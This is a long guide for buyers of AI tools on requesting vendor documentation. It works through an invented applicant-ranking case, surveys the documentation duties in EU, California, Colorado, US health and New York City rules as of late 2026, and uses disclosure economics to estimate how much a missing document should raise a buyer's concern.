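| Fear of lawsuits | Reply from lawyers; mention of privilege | A new joint test on the buyer's own records |
| Poor results | Averages without breakdowns; a report that disappears | List of all tests run, with the number of people left out of each |

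A document can be missing for more than one reason at once. A vendor may also decline a reasonable request because the buyer is small and the sale wouldn't cover an hour of a lawyer's time. The buyer can partly check this by asking whether larger customers have seen the document.

### Wording and order

A vendor can answer a vague question without revealing anything. It could say yes to "Do you test for bias?" after a glance at twenty outputs. It is much harder to give a vague answer to "When did you last compare the tool's scores for men and women, on which version and with how many applicants?", and a vendor that has done the work can reply in two lines. Each question should cover one item, as with the employer's two questions about training data.

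Offering the vendor a choice of replies also helps: the document is attached, it exists but can't be shared (with the reason), the vendor doesn't have the information, or nobody has produced it. The Virginia form does something similar for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Reviewers tick one box if the vendor hasn't done it and another if the vendor hasn't disclosed whether it has.

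Buyers should only ask for what they can use. One city's privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, and then having no idea whether the reply was good. Before asking, the buyer should work out which answer would change its decision. It should also tell the vendor what the decision is, because a vendor that knows what depends on an answer has a better reason to find it. Virginia's form states the consequence beside many of its boxes. For instance, if a vendor has not dealt with copyright in its training data, the form requires a legal review before the purchase proceeds.

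The buyer should start with easy, friendly requests. The first message can repeat the unanswered questions and ask for the name and version of the upstream model, which will often resolve gaps caused by neglect or ignorance within a week. The buyer should ask for the signed statement next, before offering confidentiality. A vendor that has never run a test can decline a confidentiality agreement as easily as a vendor with a secret, so the buyer would learn nothing from a refusal. Once the vendor has confirmed that a report exists, the buyer can learn something from its response to an offer to read the report in confidence. The joint test comes last because it takes the most work from both sides.

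Few purchases need all of these steps. For a tool that drafts meeting notes, the opening message may be enough. Many purchases involve no negotiation, since city staff often buy AI tools on a purchasing card or join a contract that another government has already signed, and accept the vendor's terms. These buyers can still send the opening message, but they have little leverage beyond declining to buy.

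### The applicant-ranking tool

To fill the gaps in its record and pin down the claim of 90% accuracy, the employer in the invented case might send the vendor this:

1. Which language model does your tool run on? Please give the developer, the name and the version.
2. Have you trained or adjusted that model on CVs or hiring decisions? If so, from what kinds of employer, and from which years?
3. What did the tool have to get right to count towards the 90%, and on how many applicants did you test it?
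4. Have you compared how often it ranks men and women, and applicants of different ethnic groups, near the top? Please answer yes or no, with the date of the last comparison and a director's signature.
5. For which jobs, or which kinds of CV, does it do worst?

A buyer would normally save the request for a signed answer for a second message. The employer includes it in the first because a tool that ranks people can harm them, and the employer would not buy one that nobody had checked for bias.

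Suppose the vendor replies within the week. It names the model and version. It says it fine-tuned the model on shortlists from four clients, whose contracts forbid it to name them. The 90% turns out to be agreement with recruiters about whom to shortlist, across 2,000 applicants. It attaches a page on limitations that it normally gives to customers after the sale. To the fourth question it answers yes, in March, and adds that its lawyers advise against sharing the results. The employer can now fill in the column it had to leave as "not known":

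| Item | Why it was missing | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the language model | The vendor doesn't have it | Read the upstream developer's model card |
| Training data the vendor added | Confidentiality owed to clients | Ask for industries, countries, years and types of job, without names |
| Meaning of the 90% | Neglect, or a wish to keep the brochure simple | Ask how many of the 2,000 the recruiters shortlisted |
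| Results by group | Fear of lawsuits, or poor results | Offer a joint test on the employer's own past applicants |
| Limitations | Neglect | None |

The third row is still important, because if the recruiters shortlisted only 200, the tool did no better than one that rejected everybody.

The missing results by group are the serious gap. The vendor has signed a yes, so it can no longer claim that it never checked them, and keeping its methods secret is a poor reason to withhold a comparison of selection rates. If the vendor agrees to the joint test, its lawyers' caution was probably genuine, and the employer will soon have its own figures. If it refuses, the reason could be legal caution or bad results, and further letters are unlikely to show which. How much a refusal should raise the employer's estimate of the chance that the tool is biased depends on how often vendors with good results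 also refuse.

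## Which documentation the law obliges vendors to provide

A vendor's refusal to provide a document is more worrying when the law requires it. A vendor that can't produce such a document is breaking the law, isn't covered by it, or is waiting for it to take effect. The last two are very common at the moment. In 2026 the EU postponed the duty that would help buyers most, and the US government repealed a similar one for hospital software. Several of the remaining duties are owed to regulators or the public and give customers no rights.

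Before telling a vendor that it owes a document, a buyer therefore has to find out who owes it, to whom, and from what date. These are the main documentation duties as of early December 2026. Government purchasing rules can add others.

| Document | Owed by | Owed to | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system (EU) | Vendor | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
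| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (EU) | Vendor | Authorities | Same |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model (EU) | Upstream developer | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Training data summary (EU) | Upstream developer | Public | Same |
| Training data summary for generative AI (California) | Developer, including some vendors | Public | Since 1 January 2026 |
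| Documentation of automated decision tools (Colorado) | Developer | Deployer | From 1 January 2027 |
| Source attributes of predictive tools in health records (US) | Developer of the certified software | Users | Since January 2025; ends 28 December 2026 |
| Yearly bias audit of hiring tools (New York City) | Employer | Public | Enforced since July 2023 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to giving a buyer the documentation it needs. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, marking exams, and filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. The employer's ranking tool clearly falls under the last of these. Vendors can claim an exemption for a tool that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly does.

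Article 13 requires the vendor (the Act's "provider") to supply *instructions for use* with such a product. The instructions must state the product's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metric used to measure it, the known conditions that make it less accurate or more dangerous, and the human oversight it needs. "90% accuracy based on internal testing" would fall short because it doesn't identify the metric. The employer most wants performance results for particular groups of people and a description of the training and test data, but the vendor must provide these only "when appropriate". It is hard to see how results by sex could be inappropriate for a hiring tool, but a vendor's lawyers might argue otherwise, and no court has ruled on the question.

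The vendor must also compile *technical documentation*, a much longer file that covers where the training data came from, how the vendor labelled and cleaned them, and how it tested the system, with dated and signed test reports. Authorities can ask for this file for ten years, but customers have no right to see it. Still, once the duty applies, a vendor can't easily tell a customer that no test reports exist.

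All of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law usually called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses that get the extra sixteen months.

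For some products the delay could become permanent. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that launched a product in 2026 and made no significant design changes could sell it for years without providing the instructions, so the employer can't call their absence a breach. The employer can still ask for a draft, because a firm that means to sell new hiring software in Europe after 2027 ought to be gathering this information by now.

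The Omnibus also weakened one excuse for not comparing groups of applicants. Vendors could previously say that the comparison required ethnicity or health data, which data protection law made risky to process. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists, among the changes now in force, a wider legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, though the conditions are strict.

Buyers can become responsible for the documentation themselves. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider. From December 2027, this might apply to an employer that pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, even though no supplier ever tested the chatbot for hiring.

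### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind the hiring tool is built on, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Model developers must give documentation to the companies that build on their models. It must be good enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do, and it must cover the model's architecture, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice also promise to answer these companies' follow-up questions within 14 days, except in exceptional cases. The vendor of the hiring tool said it didn't know what data the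 language model had learned from. If the vendor sells in Europe, the employer can reasonably ask whether it has requested the developer's documentation. The employer has no right to that documentation and may never see it, but a vendor that hasn't requested it has chosen not to find out what kind of data the model was trained on.

The Act doesn't require this documentation from developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture, unless the model is among the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". A vendor that built on a small open model may therefore be telling the truth when it says it can't get more than the model card.

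The other duty, which also applies to open models, is to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and, for text they collected from the web, the top tenth of internet domains by volume (smaller firms can list fewer). They also report the size of the data, but only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, so one model in it can have been trained on ten thousand times as much text as another.

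A vendor that fine-tunes somebody else's model seldom has to provide a summary of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally counts as a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on the shortlists of four clients takes far less than that. In the EU, then, only Article 13 might require the vendor to describe those shortlists to the employer. It applies a year from now, and requires such a description only "when appropriate".

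### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that developers make available to Californians, free or paid, including releases going back to 2022. The law sets no minimum company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning, as a developer. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their websites covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they hold, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

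On its face, this law could cover the hiring tool. The vendor would then have to publicly describe the sources of the shortlists whose owners it has promised not to name. But the vendor could fairly object that the law applies to systems that generate content, which a tool that only sorts applicants may not do. It could also object that the law applies to systems for public use, while this tool is for employers. A buyer should ask the vendor whether it thinks the law covers it and, if not, why.

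AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that it would likely be enforced through the state's general law against unfair competition, and that the California Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor compliance.

The first summaries were vague. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the start of collection at around 2018. A buyer of one OpenAI product can't tell from it which sources went into that product. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright holders can't use the summary to find out whether OpenAI used their work, and that nobody can use such summaries to compare how different models might affect particular groups of people. He likens them to "transparency theater",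 a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

Orr also doubts that more detail would help much, because a list of datasets doesn't explain why a developer chose them. The leading companies, for example, run their own web crawlers and don't disclose how they select pages, although earlier research found that such selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. This is a good argument against treating the summary as an answer to the employer's question, which is whether the training data included people like its applicants. A longer list of websites wouldn't settle that.

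A company could write a summary as general as OpenAI's in a day and tell buyers almost nothing about its data. A vendor that hasn't published one is therefore more likely to think it's exempt, or not to know about the law, than to be hiding something about its data.

xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the state is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are plain factual statements about a product, which help people compare one with another, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues.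 xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November, when one judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so even if xAI wins, the constitutional questions will remain open and other developers will still have to comply with the law. xAI published a summary while challenging the law. The lawsuit is therefore a weak reason for a vendor not to have one.

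### Colorado

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the US. It would have required developers to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an account of how they had tested it for discrimination. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, so buyers should not rely on checklists based on the 2024 version.

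The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it narrower than its predecessor, and PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people. The law still requires developers to document tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring. Deployers should receive each tool's intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, three of the things the employer has been asking for.

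It is unclear how strictly the state will apply this. Its detailed rules were still in draft in October, and the attorney general has said that enforcement will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants at least another year, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this promise is not binding and that the final rules will arrive only shortly before the start date. The Chamber has an interest in saying so, but the practical point is sound. Many honest vendors will be late, so a document missing in January 2027 will be weak evidence of anything. A document still missing that autumn should count for more.

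California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day. Under these regulations, a business that trains an automated decision tool on personal information and supplies it to another business for important decisions must give that customer the facts it needs for its own risk assessment. Zweifel-Keegan notes that many systems will fall outside the regulations, which bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy act. A small vendor may well not be covered.

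### Source attributes in US hospitals

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis. The attributes include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. On 28 October 2026 the responsible federal office published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement on 28 December. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

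When it proposed the change, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office then called itself, argued that most clinicians have neither the time nor the background to use the information. It said it had "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at a source attribute. That is a poor reason to infer that nobody had, because hospitals don't announce it when someone opens a page in their record system. The office's point about savings is harder to dismiss. It had once forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years because hospitals would choose better sepsis tools, and it could find no research showing that they had.

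Most of the public comments opposed the deletion, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters pointed out that the people who need the attributes are the hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams, who decide whether to switch a tool on at all. That seems right, and buyers differ from end users in the same way elsewhere. From 28 December a hospital will have to ask for this information in its contract. Until then it can open the attributes in its own system and save copies, which is worth an afternoon's work.

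### What the law expects of a deployer without documents

The deployer has legal duties of its own, even when the vendor provides no documentation. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, considers a company that deploys a model which someone else trained on personal data and which still contains some of that data. If the developer broke data protection law in training the model, the deployer's use may also be unlawful. The Board therefore expects the deployer to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a court or authority has already found a violation.

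The depth of the assessment depends on the risk that the deployer's use poses to people. For a tool that drafts meeting notes, it might be enough to read the developer's training data summary, search for rulings against the developer, and file a page recording both. An employer screening applicants should go further. Most urgently, it should ask what legal basis the vendor had for reusing the shortlists used for fine-tuning, since they came from real people's job applications. A certificate from the vendor doesn't settle this, because the Board doesn't treat a provider's own declaration of conformity under the AI Act as conclusive. If the model is truly anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone getting personal data out of it is insignificant, the developer's breach doesn't carry over to the deployer. But a deployer can hardly establish anonymity without documentation.

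A deployer may also have to explain the system's decisions. The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. When she asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, it cited trade secrecy. The Court held that the organisation responsible for an automated decision must explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A formula alone is not enough, but it may be enough to show how much different data would have changed the result. If the explanation would expose a trade secret, the organisation must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two interests case by case. National law can't make a general exception for trade secrets.

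In that case the agency that did the scoring had to provide the explanation. An employer that lets a tool reject applicants with no real human involvement would probably have to provide one itself, and saying that the vendor won't tell it how the tool works is not an explanation. Before buying, the employer should ask the vendor to show, using a sample CV, which changes would move the applicant up or down the ranking. If the vendor can't do this, a recruiter with the authority and time to depart from the ranking should make the decisions. The rule would then no longer apply, because it covers only fully automated decisions, but it would still apply if the recruiter approved every ranking without reading it.

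In the United States the pressure comes mainly from discrimination law. An employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless it can show that the method is job-related and necessary. Not knowing how the method works is no defence. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to an applicant's claim over an automated tool. An employer that accepted a vendor's refusal to provide documentation and ran no test of its own would have no evidence of testing to offer.

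*Mobley v. Workday*, the case in which the court shielded the company's bias tests, shows that vendors can be sued as well as employers. In July 2024 the judge allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, which had allegedly delegated to it the job of screening and rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over pursue their age discrimination claim together. She hasn't decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings don't release the employers that used it, so a buyer could still be liable even if its vendor is too.

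Hospitals have a comparable duty under the federal nondiscrimination rule for health care. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool that supports decisions about patients uses factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The source attributes included that information. After 28 December developers no longer have to provide it, though hospitals must still try to find it out.

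### New York City's hiring audits

Even when a law requires a document to be published, its absence isn't always informative. The clearest example is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. It requires a yearly audit by an independent auditor, and the employer must post a summary before using the tool. A vendor can commission one audit for many customers from their pooled data, but an employer may rely on it only if it is new to the tool or contributed its own data.

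The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions that people reached from other evidence. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets that test and doesn't have to publish the decision. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one whose recruiters treat the score as a minor factor. For this reason, Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers for which their students found no audit were breaking the law.

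In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit, based in part on the city's own enforcement records, of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that didn't comply. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The sample is small, and the violations are only potential because the auditors, like everyone else, had difficulty establishing how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. But the comptroller's figure makes it much harder to believe that nearly all the missing audits have an innocent explanation.

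Employers also had little reason to fear being caught. The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, so few could have complained. Those who tried may not have got through, because the city's helpline operators misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

Even a proven breach would show only that an employer failed to post an audit, not that the tool is biased, though some employers do seem to withhold audits with unfavorable results.

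If the employer in the invented case recruits in New York City and gives the ranking more weight than anything else, it can't lawfully use the tool without such an audit. The vendor's March comparison doesn't count unless an independent auditor carried it out. The employer can also look for audit results without going through the vendor's lawyers, because the law means that any New York employer already relying on the same tool should have posted selection rates and impact ratios for men and women and for each ethnic group. The vendor won't name its clients, but the employer can search company careers pages for the tool's name.

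## How much a missing document should change the buyer's estimate

A vendor can lawfully withhold a document and still have something to hide. The employer in the invented case knows that in March its vendor compared the ranking tool's results for men and women, and that the vendor's lawyers advise against sharing the comparison. The employer must use this to estimate how likely the tool is to be biased.

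Economists have studied a general version of this problem since about 1980, asking what a buyer should infer when a seller knows how good its product is but says nothing. Their first answer was that the buyer should assume the worst. Much of the later work explains why that assumption is usually too harsh.

### Why every seller but the worst should disclose

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or understate its contents, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would earn more by saying "at least seven". By the same logic, the buyer should expect an unlabelled box to be empty.

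Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Consider a hypothetical market of 100 vendors, with 20 at each of five levels of quality. Each vendor knows its own level and can prove it for free, and buyers pay according to the level they expect.

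1. If all 100 vendors stay silent, buyers expect the average level, which is 3. Vendors at levels 4 and 5 would earn more by proving their level, so they do.
2. The silent vendors are now at levels 1 to 3 and average 2. Vendors at level 3 therefore gain by disclosing too.
3. That leaves levels 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so level 2 discloses.
4. Only level 1 is still silent, and a buyer who meets a silent vendor correctly expects a 1.

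Economists call this *unraveling*. If it described the AI market, a buyer could treat any blank as a sign of the worst product on sale. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result. Among other things, sellers must know their own quality, disclosure must be free, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom's model also assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". Buyers of AI systems can rarely tell, for example, whether a vendor that shows three test results ran three tests or thirty.

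Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. If a vendor's brochure quotes accuracy of 88%, 91% and 94% for three kinds of job, the employer should expect no more than 88% for the kinds left out. This assumes that the vendor has results for those other jobs, and it may not.

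### Vendors with no results to show

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 vendors, 8 at each of the five levels, have never tested their products, and that buyers can't tell which ones. The other 60 have results, 12 at each level.

Vendors with results at levels 3, 4 and 5 still publish them. The 12 at level 1 and the 12 at level 2 don't, because buyers may assume they never ran a test. Of the 64 vendors that publish nothing, 40 are untested and average level 3, and 24 are hiding a poor result. Their overall average is (40 × 3 + 12 × 1 + 12 × 2) ÷ 64, or about 2.4. A vendor at level 2 benefits from being taken for a 2.4, while a vendor at level 3 would look worse if it stopped publishing, so no vendor has a reason to change.

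This is the argument of Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which concerned company managers who keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts. In the example, a silent vendor is worse than the overall average of 3 but much better than the worst. Its chance of being at level 1 or 2 is 40 in 64, or 63%, compared with 40% for a vendor picked at random. The more vendors lack results, the less a buyer can infer from silence:

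| Share of vendors with no test results | Levels that hide their results | Average level of silent vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 1 and 2 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 1 and 2 | 2.8 |

Nobody knows the true share for AI vendors, though the FactSheets suggest it isn't small. Sellers' ignorance also seems to matter in other markets. *Effects of Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets* examines a rule that made home sellers give buyers a certified energy audit. Under the rule, prices reflected efficiency more closely and people invested more in saving energy. The study concludes that sellers had previously been as poorly informed as buyers.

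In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) explains that the problem arises when untested sellers have no credible way to show that they are untested. The signed yes-or-no statement described earlier gives them one. Once vendors have honestly signed, the 24 with results to hide can't pass for untested firms. Buyers would expect a 1.5 from any vendor that signed "yes" and then refused to share, so level 2 vendors would disclose and unraveling would resume. The employer's vendor has signed "yes", so a refusal from it is more worrying than the blank in its brochure was. However, it has a legal reason to refuse, which these models leave out.

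### Cost, deliberate ignorance and reputation

Disclosure also costs money. Suppose vendors are spread evenly across quality levels 1 to 5, each level is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and a vendor can prove its level only by paying an independent laboratory $12,500. If every vendor is silent, every product sells for $30,000. A vendor at level 5 will pay for the test, because it can then sell for $50,000 and keep $37,500. The remaining silent vendors average 2.5, so their products sell for $25,000. A vendor at level 4 will also pay, because it keeps $27,500 after the test. The silent price then falls to $20,000, but a vendor at level 3 would keep only $17,500 after testing, so it stays silent. A third of the silent vendors are therefore of average quality and are silent only because of the cost of the test.

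A test fee is a greater burden on a firm with three customers than on one with three thousand. A missing document is therefore weaker evidence when the vendor is very small than when it is large, at least for tests that carry a fee.

In these examples, untested vendors are as good as the others on average. If vendors skip tests because they expect bad results, the untested group is below average, and a missing result should lower the buyer's estimate more than the table suggests. Dranove and Jin cite Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), who showed that a duty to disclose can lead sellers to collect less information. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. A buyer who asks for a list of every test a vendor has run should therefore also name the tests it expects, so that a vendor doesn't look better just because it ran fewer.

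Some good sellers don't disclose because they don't need to prove their quality. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades that restaurants could choose to post online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse inspections generally posted less often, as the theory predicts, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need a certificate. A vendor with famous customers may leave a city's questionnaire unanswered for the same reason, and the buyer would be wrong to infer much from that.

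Documents can also be missing because of ordinary disorganisation. Breshears (2022) studied a city that requires home sellers to publish an energy assessment. Sellers of efficient homes were more likely to comply, but some of the most efficient homes had no published assessment, apparently because sellers and estate agents had failed to coordinate. Experienced agents complied more often. Similarly, a vendor's engineers may have produced a good test report that its sales staff have never seen.

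Dranove and Jin's literature review covers several more exceptions. Two rival sellers may both keep quiet because open comparison would start a price war. A seller with a good result this year may withhold it because customers would then expect to see next year's result too, which could be worse. These exceptions make silence less informative than in the simple model, by an amount a buyer can only guess.

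### What people infer from silence

These models assume that buyers reason perfectly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested how well real people do. They paid 324 people, most of them undergraduates, to play a game in pairs for 45 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, so the receiver's interests were like a buyer's and the sender's were like a seller's.

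Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and about 80% of the 3s, but only 45% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Receivers knew that senders had a motive to hide low numbers, and still guessed too high when they got no report:

| Group | True average when the sender was silent | Average guess | True average, last 15 rounds | Average guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
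| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback after every round, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Telling receivers the true number after each round worked best, and by the end they had almost stopped overestimating. When Jin and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold in an extra round, receivers' mistakes were about as large as before. Showing players how often everyone in the session had reported each number did not improve their guesses. Receivers also guessed too high in a version with ten numbers instead of five.

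The theory of unraveling would also have misled these players. A receiver who assumed the worst and guessed 1 after every silence would have been about 0.7 too low on average, because many silent senders held a 2 or a 3. Those senders were behaving sensibly, since someone with a 2 who kept quiet could expect a guess of about 2.2. Most senders judged the receivers accurately, but the receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers, and so overestimated the numbers that silent senders held.

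Jin and colleagues conclude that markets can be relied on to expose poor products only when buyers learn about their mistakes quickly and precisely. Someone who buys cereal for its crunch learns this way, but an employer with a ranking tool mostly doesn't, because it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Experience with earlier purchases is therefore unlikely to correct how a buyer interprets a missing document. Most players were also either close to fully naive about silence or hardly naive at all, so two members of a purchasing team can draw very different conclusions from the same missing document. It helps if each writes down their estimate as a number.

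The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes open a film "cold", without letting critics see it first. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), whose work Jin and colleagues summarise, found that studios do this with their weaker films and that audiences don't fully allow for it.

### Behind the missing drug trials

Researchers can seldom check what was in documents that companies didn't publish, but the US drug regulator holds trial results that never reached a medical journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what the journals had printed.

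The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive. So the regulator had judged 22 of the 23 unpublished trials negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

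Silence is about as incriminating here as it can be, so an AI buyer shouldn't treat this case as typical. All of these trials had taken place, so no company was silent for lack of results. The closest equivalent is an AI vendor that has confirmed a test exists but won't share it. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell how many of the unpublished trials the companies had held back and how many the journals had turned down. A buyer who worried only about missing reports would have trusted the 11 flattering articles.

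### The likelihood ratio

The drug trials contain everything needed to put a number on silence. Of the disappointing trials, 61% went unpublished (22 of 36). Of the successful ones, 2.6% did (1 of 38). Silence was therefore about 23 times as common among bad trials as among good ones, and this figure is the *likelihood ratio*. A buyer can use it as follows:

odds of a problem after the silence = odds before × likelihood ratio

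likelihood ratio = share of vendors with the problem that are silent ÷ share of vendors without it that are silent

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 20% risk means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The formula for updating the odds is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Milgrom's paper uses it in the same form.

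The "odds before" come from the *base rate*, meaning how common the problem is among products of this kind. A buyer who leaves out the base rate can easily misread a likelihood ratio of 2 as meaning that the product is twice as likely to be bad as good.

### The estimate for the applicant-ranking tool

Suppose the employer thinks that 20% of tools like this one are too biased to use. It also thinks that 90% of vendors with a biased tool would leave results by group out of their brochure, compared with 45% of vendors with a sound one. These rates, like the others in this example, are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a brochure without those results raises the odds that the tool is too biased from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability from 20% to 33%.

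Among 1,000 vendors at the same rates, 200 have a biased tool, and 180 of those are silent. The other 800 have a sound tool, and 360 of those are silent. So 540 vendors are silent, and 180 of them, or one third, have a biased tool.

Now suppose that only 10% of sound vendors leave the results out. The same 180 biased vendors still leave them out, but only 80 sound vendors do, so the risk that a vendor with missing results is biased is 180 in 260, or 69%. Buyers learn more by asking how often a good vendor would withhold a document than by asking the more usual question, whether a bad vendor would, because the answer to that is nearly always yes.

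The vendor's signed "yes" barely changes the estimate by itself, because a vendor could sign it truthfully whether its March results were good or bad. So the employer offers to read the March comparison under a confidentiality agreement or, if the lawyers object, to run a joint test on its own past applicants and keep the result between the two companies. Suppose that, among vendors that were silent at first, 60% of those with a biased tool would refuse both offers, as would 10% of those with a sound one. Refusing both then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds that the tool is biased from 0.5 to 3, and the risk from 33% to 75%.

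A refusal counts for more when the request was easy to accept. If the employer had asked only for the March report, many sound vendors would have refused on their lawyers' advice, as Workday did in court. If 40% of them did, the ratio would be 1.5 and the risk only 43%. The option of a joint test gives a vendor less excuse to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a problem.

If the vendor accepts the test, the buyer's estimate of the risk should fall even before anyone runs it. On the same figures, 40% of biased vendors and 90% of sound ones would accept, so acceptance lowers the risk from 33% to 18%. A buyer who counts a refusal against the vendor but gives no credit for acceptance is making an arithmetic error.

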